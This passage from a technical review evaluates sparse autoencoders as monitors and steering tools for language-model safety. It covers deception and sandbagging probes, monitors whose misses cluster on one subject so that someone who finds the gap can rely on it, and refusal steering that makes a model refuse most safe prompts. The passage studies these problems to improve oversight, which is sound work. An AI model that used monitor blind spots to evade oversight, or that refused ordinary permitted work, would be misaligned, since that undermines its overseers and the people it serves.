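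*Beyond Liars' Bench*, which reported similar scores for SAE and raw detectors, gives a starker example of poor transfer. A logistic probe on Mistral Small 3.1, at about two-thirds of the model's depth, scored 0.84 when the model lied about itself in a persuasion game but 0.13 when it denied knowing how to do something hazardous. A score this far below 0.5 means the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Since raw probes can transfer this badly, matching their scores does little to show that SAE detectors are reliable.

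A model may represent different types of deception separately. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved the AUC by 0.032 with a single general probe, but by up to 0.108 when they chose the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight. If a model uses different directions for different types, even a perfect SAE would have no single latent for deception. The result supports the first of DeepMind's four explanations, at least for deception.

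Yoo and Skapars also found some evidence that choosing interpretable directions can help a probe generalise, the idea that originally made SAEs attractive. They used 100 principal components of the role-play activations (the directions of greatest variation) rather than SAE features. A language model read examples from both ends of each component and judged how well the contrast would carry over to other kinds of deception. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated components scored 0.881 instead of 0.706 on one insider-trading scenario, and 0.662 instead of 0.606 on sandbagging. The study covers one model and one training set.

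Probes on raw activations have also improved since the 2025 comparisons. *Telling FIBS* (2026) lists probes that learn which parts of a long text to weight or that combine several layers, and some are already used in production systems. An SAE detector now has to outperform these rather than a linear probe on the last token. In the most favourable recent result for sparse codes, the DL-FISTA experiment of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, solver-based codes outperformed raw activations by less than 0.2 percentage points.

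### Why it matters where the misses fall

An average score does not show which prompts a detector misses. If AUROC falls by 0.048, the detector could be ranking every harmful prompt slightly less well, or it could be ranking about 10% of them, perhaps all on one subject, no better than chance and the rest as well as before.

The second pattern is much more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people each send five harmful requests, each person sticks to one subject, and 200 of them ask about poisons. Both monitors in the table miss 20% of the harmful requests, and the operator investigates anyone who triggers even one alarm.

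| Monitor | Requests missed | People who never trigger an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Misses each request with a 20% chance, independently | 1,000 of 5,000 | Fewer than 1 on average |
| Misses every request about poisons and no others | 1,000 of 5,000 | 200 |

If a monitor misses 20% of requests at random, the chance that it misses five requests in a row from the same person is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if its misses are concentrated on requests about poisons, it misses all of those requests, however many a person makes. Someone who discovers this gap can rely on it, and so can anyone they tell.

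The concentrated pattern is also harder to find. Any reasonably large sample of harmful prompts would reveal a random miss rate of about 20%, but the monitor that misses only prompts about poisons would appear perfect if the engineer's test prompts happened to include none.

Several SAE distortions cause misses that cluster in particular kinds of input. When a concept is split, whole subtypes of it activate other latents; when it is absorbed, the general latent stays inactive on specific cases; and when the dictionary lacks it, the monitor misses it every time. For example, the "living room" latent was inactive on the French translation of the phrase. Raw probes can also miss particular kinds of input, as the deception results show, so an engineer should measure recall separately for each subject and language with either detector.

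### Finding concepts that nobody listed

In all of these tests, the researchers knew which concept they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are weakest in this setting and more useful for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

In one application of SAEs, researchers led by Movva wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on vectors representing the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or directly prompting a language model. Movva and colleagues also applied a similar method to the human ratings that companies use to train chat models, and found that raters often preferred toxic responses.

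Distortions do less harm when researchers use an SAE to generate hypotheses, because they can test those hypotheses without it. Suppose a latent for headlines about protests is active on only 60% of them. A detector built on that latent would miss the other 40%, but a researcher who reads the latent's description can label every headline for protests and test the idea directly. Peng, Movva and colleagues make this argument about unreliable latents in general. However, if the dictionary has no latent for a concept, the search cannot find that concept, and the results give no sign that it is missing.

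The safety studies made several discoveries of this sort, mostly about faults in their own data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training any of their final detectors, so the raw probe's excellent score is partly due to an SAE. Bricken, Marcus and their co-authors found that their classifier treated instructions about academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness. In a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a successful latent relied on full stops, because the AI texts ended with them more often.

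An ordinary probe can also reveal such faults. Kantamneni and colleagues ran theirs over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it, too, responded most to punctuation. An SAE makes the search quicker because public SAE collections already include feature descriptions. It also separates several clues that a single probe would blend.

Audits of whole models have a similar history. Marks describes an auditing game in which SAE methods at first seemed to be the best tool, but searching the training data by meaning later turned out to be a good alternative. Marks still sees a role for SAEs when no labelled data can separate two explanations of a model's behaviour, such as whether it tells people what it believes or what they want to hear. An engineer who recognises the relevant latents could then remove one without collecting such data. Marks demonstrated this by removing gender information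 from a classifier of professions, but simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task.

### An SAE collection built for safety

General-purpose SAEs have few latents for rare harmful subjects, so a natural remedy is to train SAEs on text about those subjects. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, on conversations about pornography, politics, violence and terror. They published descriptions of 1,758 related latents from five layers.

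To find these latents, they wrote pairs of queries that were as similar as possible except that only one contained the harmful concept, then looked for latents that were active on that query but not on the other. The table shows how many safety-related latents they found in SAEs with different numbers of active latents, all trained on the output of one part of layer 17.

| Active latents (k) | Squared reconstruction error | Safety-related latents found |
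|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The SAE with by far the best reconstruction contained no usable safety latents. It had 2,000 latents active for inputs with only 2,048 entries, so training put almost no pressure on any latent to have a distinct meaning. An engineer who chose an SAE by reconstruction error would have picked the worst one for finding safety latents.

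The collection is better suited to exploring the model than to monitoring it. For the SAE with the most safety latents, the correlation between a latent's actual activity and the activity predicted from its description averaged only 0.29. Weng and colleagues' quick test for choosing an SAE counts any latent that separates more than 25% of the query pairs. A latent that separates 30% of them is a useful clue to what the model represents, but on its own it would miss most harmful queries. They compared their SAEs with one another but did not test them against raw probes as detectors. An engineer could still use the latents to find subtypes of harm that the existing test prompts leave out, then write labelled examples of each and train a raw probe on them.

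## What goes wrong when steering through an SAE

Steering changes the activation itself, so a faulty atom or code affects every later layer, whereas a monitor that misreads a latent gives a wrong alarm without changing the model's computation. Engineers also tend to push latents well beyond their natural values when steering, which magnifies small faults.

### The operations

As before, dᵢ is the atom of the edited latent and zᵢ is the latent's current value.

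| Operation | New activation |
|---|---|
| Add α times the atom | x + αdᵢ |
| Clamp the latent to a value c | x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ |
| Zero the latent | x − zᵢdᵢ |
| Multiply the latent by m | x + (m − 1)zᵢdᵢ |
| Clamp the latent and drop the error term | x̂ + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ |

Adding to a latent and clamping it to a fixed value have different effects when the latent is already active. Suppose its value is 0 on one token and 6 on the next. Adding 4 gives 4 and 10. Clamping to 4 gives 4 on both, which weakens the concept on the second token even though the edit was meant to strengthen it.

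All five steering operations go wrong if the atom is wrong. Adding uses only the atom, so encoder errors can't affect it. The other four also depend on the code, so they also go wrong if the encoder returns a wrong value.

### Following each distortion through an edit

Suppose the first entry of an activation represents harmful intent and the second represents detonators. A harmful request about detonators then has the activation (1, 1). If the detonator latent has fully absorbed the harmful-intent direction, its decoder vector is also (1, 1), ignoring length. It reconstructs the whole activation by itself, and the general latent for harmful intent stays at zero. Zeroing the general latent therefore removes nothing. Zeroing the detonator latent gives (0, 0), which removes the harmful intent but also the subject of the request.

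Clamping the general latent to 1 has the opposite problem. It leaves the activation (1, 0) unchanged but turns (1, 1) into (2, 1), which has twice the intended amount of harmful intent.

Absorption leaves the general latent's atom correct, so an engineer can remove the concept using the atom alone, without the SAE's code. If d is the atom scaled to length one, then x − (x · d)d removes the component of x along d. This turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), as intended. If d overlapped with the detonator direction, the same step would also remove part of the detonator direction.

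Splitting a concept across several latents causes incomplete edits. If four latents each carry a quarter of a concept, zeroing one leaves three quarters in place.

When an atom mixes two positively correlated concepts, raising the latent raises both. The one-latent SAE in the earlier hedging example learned an atom of about (0.97, 0.23). Adding 10 times this atom adds 9.7 of the first concept and 2.3 of the second. Each concept has a natural strength of 1, so the edit adds the second concept at more than twice its natural strength. If the concepts are negatively correlated, the atom can have a negative component for the second concept, and the edit then suppresses that concept.

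Dropping the error term changes the activation even if nobody edits a latent, as in the earlier TopK example, which lost its harmful intent. The change affects every token that passes through the SAE, including those in requests that need no steering.

Running a model on unedited reconstructions shows how much damage dropping the error term does. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 68.8% to 66.5%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 82.5% to 85.7%. Dropping the error term was therefore nearly harmless for that SAE, but in Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's tests, reconstructions from the early and middle layers of Llama 3 8B did far more damage.

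### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler ways of steering the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The researchers tested two layers in each model, taking 500 concepts per layer from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, they added the latent's atom at 14 strengths while the model answered ten ordinary instructions. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to measure the result.

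A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

The simplest baseline, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and steers along the result. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 uses labelled examples to train a single direction for both detection and steering. LoRA trains a small set of added weights. The table gives averages over the four layers.

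| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting and fine-tuning did far better than the SAEs at steering. Difference in means also beat the SAEs, even though it adds a single direction, as SAE steering does.

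Wu and colleagues partly blame the poor steering results on the descriptions of the SAEs' latents, which often name particular words and miss broader ideas. If a description is wrong, the benchmark scores a latent's atom on a concept that the latent never represented. A lack of suitable latents is not an obvious explanation, because the concepts came from these descriptions. Neither is a poor choice of steering strength, because Wu and colleagues tuned it for each concept.

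### Detecting a concept and causing it

In AxBench, using labelled texts to choose SAE latents made them much better at detecting concepts but slightly worse at steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAEs, so good detection without good steering is not unique to SAEs.

A two-dimensional example shows why this can happen. Suppose a concept adds (1, 1) to the activation, and an unrelated factor adds varying amounts of (0, 1). The detector (1, 0) measures the concept perfectly because the unrelated factor does not change the first entry. But adding (1, 0) is the same as adding (1, 1) and subtracting (0, 1), so steering with the detector introduces the concept and also suppresses the unrelated factor.

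An SAE can avoid this problem because its encoder rows are separate from its atoms. But even a correct atom may not produce the expected behaviour if later layers use its direction for something else.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured separately how well a latent detects a concept and how well it causes the model to express it. They passed each latent's atom through the model's output layer to find the 20 tokens it promotes most. A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they raised the latent sharply on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how likely the model then was to produce a token on the list.

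A layer 8 latent that activated on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Raising it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A layer 22 latent for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Raising it moderately led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

Arad and colleagues scored 6,800 latents across all layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores, those in the last third tended to have high output scores, and few latents scored high on both.

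A latent's activity during a refusal is also a poor guide to whether it causes refusal. O'Brien and colleagues recorded Phi-3 Mini's refusal to explain how to make a petrol bomb and listed the 52 latents active on at least two of its tokens. They then clamped each latent to 12 and tested the model on a sample of 250 prompts. Only 13 raised the refusal rate for unsafe prompts above the unsteered 58%. One of the others, a latent for philosophy, lowered it to 34%.

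### Better results with better-chosen latents

Arad and colleagues reran AxBench on Gemma 2 9B and then discarded latents with low output scores. The table compares their results with those of Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
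| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

This time, SAE steering came close to the trained methods, even though the rerun's edits dropped the error term. At layer 20, most of the improvement came from discarding latents. At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement was already present in the rerun with all latents. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or inconsistent ratings may explain the improvement in that rerun.

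The filtered scores also cover only concepts whose latents passed, whereas the baseline scores cover every concept. The filter doesn't help an engineer who needs a concept with no passing latent. Still, the layer 20 result is good evidence that the choice of latent caused much of the original failure.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They looked for latents whose activity predicted each tag, kept only the best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several forums, SAE steering of Gemma 2 9B scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting.

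The tags may have been easier to steer towards, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the original concepts. But that can't be the whole explanation, because SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for whether an answer contained the concept, which it had not done with the automatic descriptions. Better tuning may not explain the improvement, since Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept.

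Leaving out the output-score filter lowered the scores only modestly, so some latents chosen purely as detectors also steer well. This seems to contradict AxBench, where better detectors did not steer better. The results probably differ because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best-matching pairs of tags and latents, while AxBench required a latent for every concept on its list. Jørgensen and Hansen still call steering a kind of controlled damage and consider it more useful for research than for products.

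Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied edits that combine many latents. Existing methods score each latent by how differently it behaves on examples with and without the target behaviour, then use the highest-scoring ones. In tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, the benefit of adding latents levelled off, and adding more sometimes made the results worse. Randomly replacing the lower half of the top 100 with other fairly high-scoring latents sometimes improved the results.

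Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to feature splitting, which can give similar latents very different scores. To compensate, they added the latents whose atoms were closest to those of the top-scoring latents. The success rate rose in all 24 combinations of model, task and selection method, but only by 1.4 percentage points on average. The tasks were making a text more positive or negative, reducing toxicity, and choosing between a document's claims and the model's own knowledge.

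Even before this change, the SAE methods beat difference in means in 20 of the 24 comparisons. In AxBench, which steered with single latents, difference in means did better. The tasks differ, but the results suggest that SAE steering works better with a group of latents chosen from labelled examples than with a single latent.

### Refusal steering and its cost

O'Brien and colleagues took the refusal latent for their main experiments from an SAE with 24,576 latents on layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini. The table compares clamping the latent to two values with adding a safety instruction to the prompt. The multi-turn attacks begin with innocent questions and gradually move towards a harmful request.

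| Measure | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| MMLU score | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K score | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Steering made the model much safer on single prompts, but at a steering strength of 12 it also refused most safe prompts, and its maths score fell by more than half. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model was giving wrong answers. On MMLU, it chose option C far too often.

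The researchers added the SAE's error term back in these runs, so the missing error term did not cause the drop in benchmark scores. Raising the philosophy latent also lowered scores, in some cases by more than raising the refusal latent did, so the damage is not specific to refusal.

The choice of latent clearly affected the results. With another refusal latent also clamped to 12, the model refused 79.1% of unsafe prompts and 19.5% of safe ones, and its GSM8K score fell only to 76.9%.

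Steering strength mattered even more in a second experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B. Clamping one latent to 2 raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 59.8% to 76.5% and lowered GSM8K accuracy only slightly, from 78.9% to 76.6%. Clamping the same latent to 3 added about six points to the refusal rate, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 7.1%. An engineer who measured only refusals could miss this drop. Nelson and colleagues found that retraining an SAE can change both its atoms and its codes, so tuned values like these do not carry over to a retrained SAE.

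Weak edits sometimes gave large benefits with little loss of general performance. O'Brien and colleagues tested attacks that add automatically optimised text to a harmful request. Clamping two refusal latents in Phi-3 Mini to a value of 4 reduced the attacks' success rate from 53.8% to 13.0%. The model's MMLU score fell by three points, and its GSM8K score rose by two.

Steering only when a classifier flagged a prompt as unsafe also avoided much of the damage. But refusals of unsafe prompts rose by 27.6 percentage points instead of 37.7, because the classifier missed some of those prompts.

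These results suggest that the latent and the steering strength both contribute to the problem, but they don't rule out the dictionary as a cause. If a dictionary atom mixes several concepts, a stronger edit adds more of all of them. Comparing the SAE with another steering method at the same level of safety would help to separate these causes.

### Whether sparse edits stay localised

An edit is localised if it changes the target behaviour and little else. Comparing methods at their default strengths can't show that an edit is localised, because a weak edit also leaves most things unchanged. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore compared SAE edits with dense steering at matched strengths in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*. They matched the edits either by their effect on behaviour or by the size of the change to the activation. The dense steering direction was the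 difference between the average activation on prompts the model refused and the average on harmful prompts it answered.

Most of the researchers' tests measured how efficiently each method suppressed refusal. On Gemma 2 9B, when both methods changed only the same layer, dense steering had a larger effect than SAE edits at every strength they compared. The SAE edits had at first seemed more effective for the same total change, but in that comparison dense steering had spread its change over all the layers.

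They also restricted dense steering to combinations of the atoms in the SAE edit, which could reproduce 68% to 84% of the refusal direction's length. Dense steering still did better, although the difference at the lowest strength was within statistical error. At the two higher strengths, it kept about two thirds of its lead. Missing directions therefore explain only part of the SAE's disadvantage, and the rest comes from how the SAE edit combined its atoms.

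On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, SAE edits did much better than dense steering across all layers. Luo and colleagues did not run the single-layer comparison on these models, so the gap may partly reflect the same mismatch.

Results were worse on Gemma 2 2B, where the GSM8K score was 44 to 50 percentage points lower with SAE edits than with dense steering. At the highest matched strength, one safety classifier labelled 48% of the SAE-steered answers harmful. A second classifier, which checked whether the answer carried out the harmful request, labelled 1% harmful, so the apparent control over behaviour was mostly a measurement error.

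Editing only a limited set of SAE latents can still harm a model's other abilities. In a 9B model, switching off a large random set of latents lowered accuracy on the math benchmark GSM8K from 70% to 38%.

A safety engineer is more likely to want to strengthen refusal. Luo and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B with a set of harmful prompts. Without steering, the model answered these prompts 90.8% of the time and scored 70.0% on GSM8K. The table gives the size of the change relative to the length of the activation.

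| Size of change | Harmful prompts answered, dense | Harmful prompts answered, SAE | GSM8K, dense | GSM8K, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 36.3% | 17.3% | 67.1% | 51.3% |
| 0.30 | 29.1% | 11.7% | 67.5% | 39.8% |
| 0.42 | 18.1% | 5.2% | 67.7% | 13.5% |

At the same size of change, the SAE edit prevented more harmful answers than dense steering. But dense steering with a larger change of 0.42 was nearly as safe as the SAE edit at 0.24, and the model solved 67.7% of the maths problems, compared with 51.3% under the SAE edit. Excessive strength therefore can't fully explain the SAE edit's lower maths score.

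The way latents are selected probably contributes to the problem. Luo and colleagues ranked latents by how closely their atoms matched the refusal direction. The highest-ranked latents behaved differently on refused and answered prompts, but those far down the list hardly did. A large group therefore includes many latents with little connection to refusal, and amplifying the group amplifies those latents too.

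### Spillover onto other concepts

Some side effects would remain even with a perfect dictionary and the right latent. If g is the gradient of a later latent's value with respect to the activation, then adding α times the atom dᵢ changes that value by approximately

α(g · dᵢ)

In superposition, directions overlap, so adding one usually moves the activation along others too. Two random directions in Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.013. Adding an atom of length one at a strength of 300, which is within the range Jørgensen and Hansen tried, would move the activation by about 4 along a typical unrelated direction.

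Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether the side effects of steering can be predicted beforehand. In each of four models, Duan added the atoms of 300 latents, one at a time. Duan measured how consistently each atom changed the output across texts, and how many later latents it disturbed relative to the size of its effect. Duan then tried to predict both measures from simple statistics, such as how close an atom is to other atoms and how often its latent is active at the same time as others.

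The predictions worked well for GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, and less well for Gemma 2 2B. On new texts, the latents that Duan predicted would steer cleanly in GPT-2 small were more consistent and caused less spillover. The clear benefit was consistency in Pythia and reduced spillover in Llama. The most useful statistic differed between models, so an engineer would have to refit the predictor for each model and SAE.

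Sparsity can reduce spillover. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compared an SAE trained with an L1 penalty to an otherwise identical autoencoder trained with an L2 penalty, which does not encourage zeros. In Qwen, Phi and Llama models, steering through the L2 version caused up to 4.9 times as much unintended movement relative to the prototypes of other classes. This does not contradict the advantage of dense steering on Gemma 2 9B, because the L2 autoencoder is not a dense direction built for the target behaviour.
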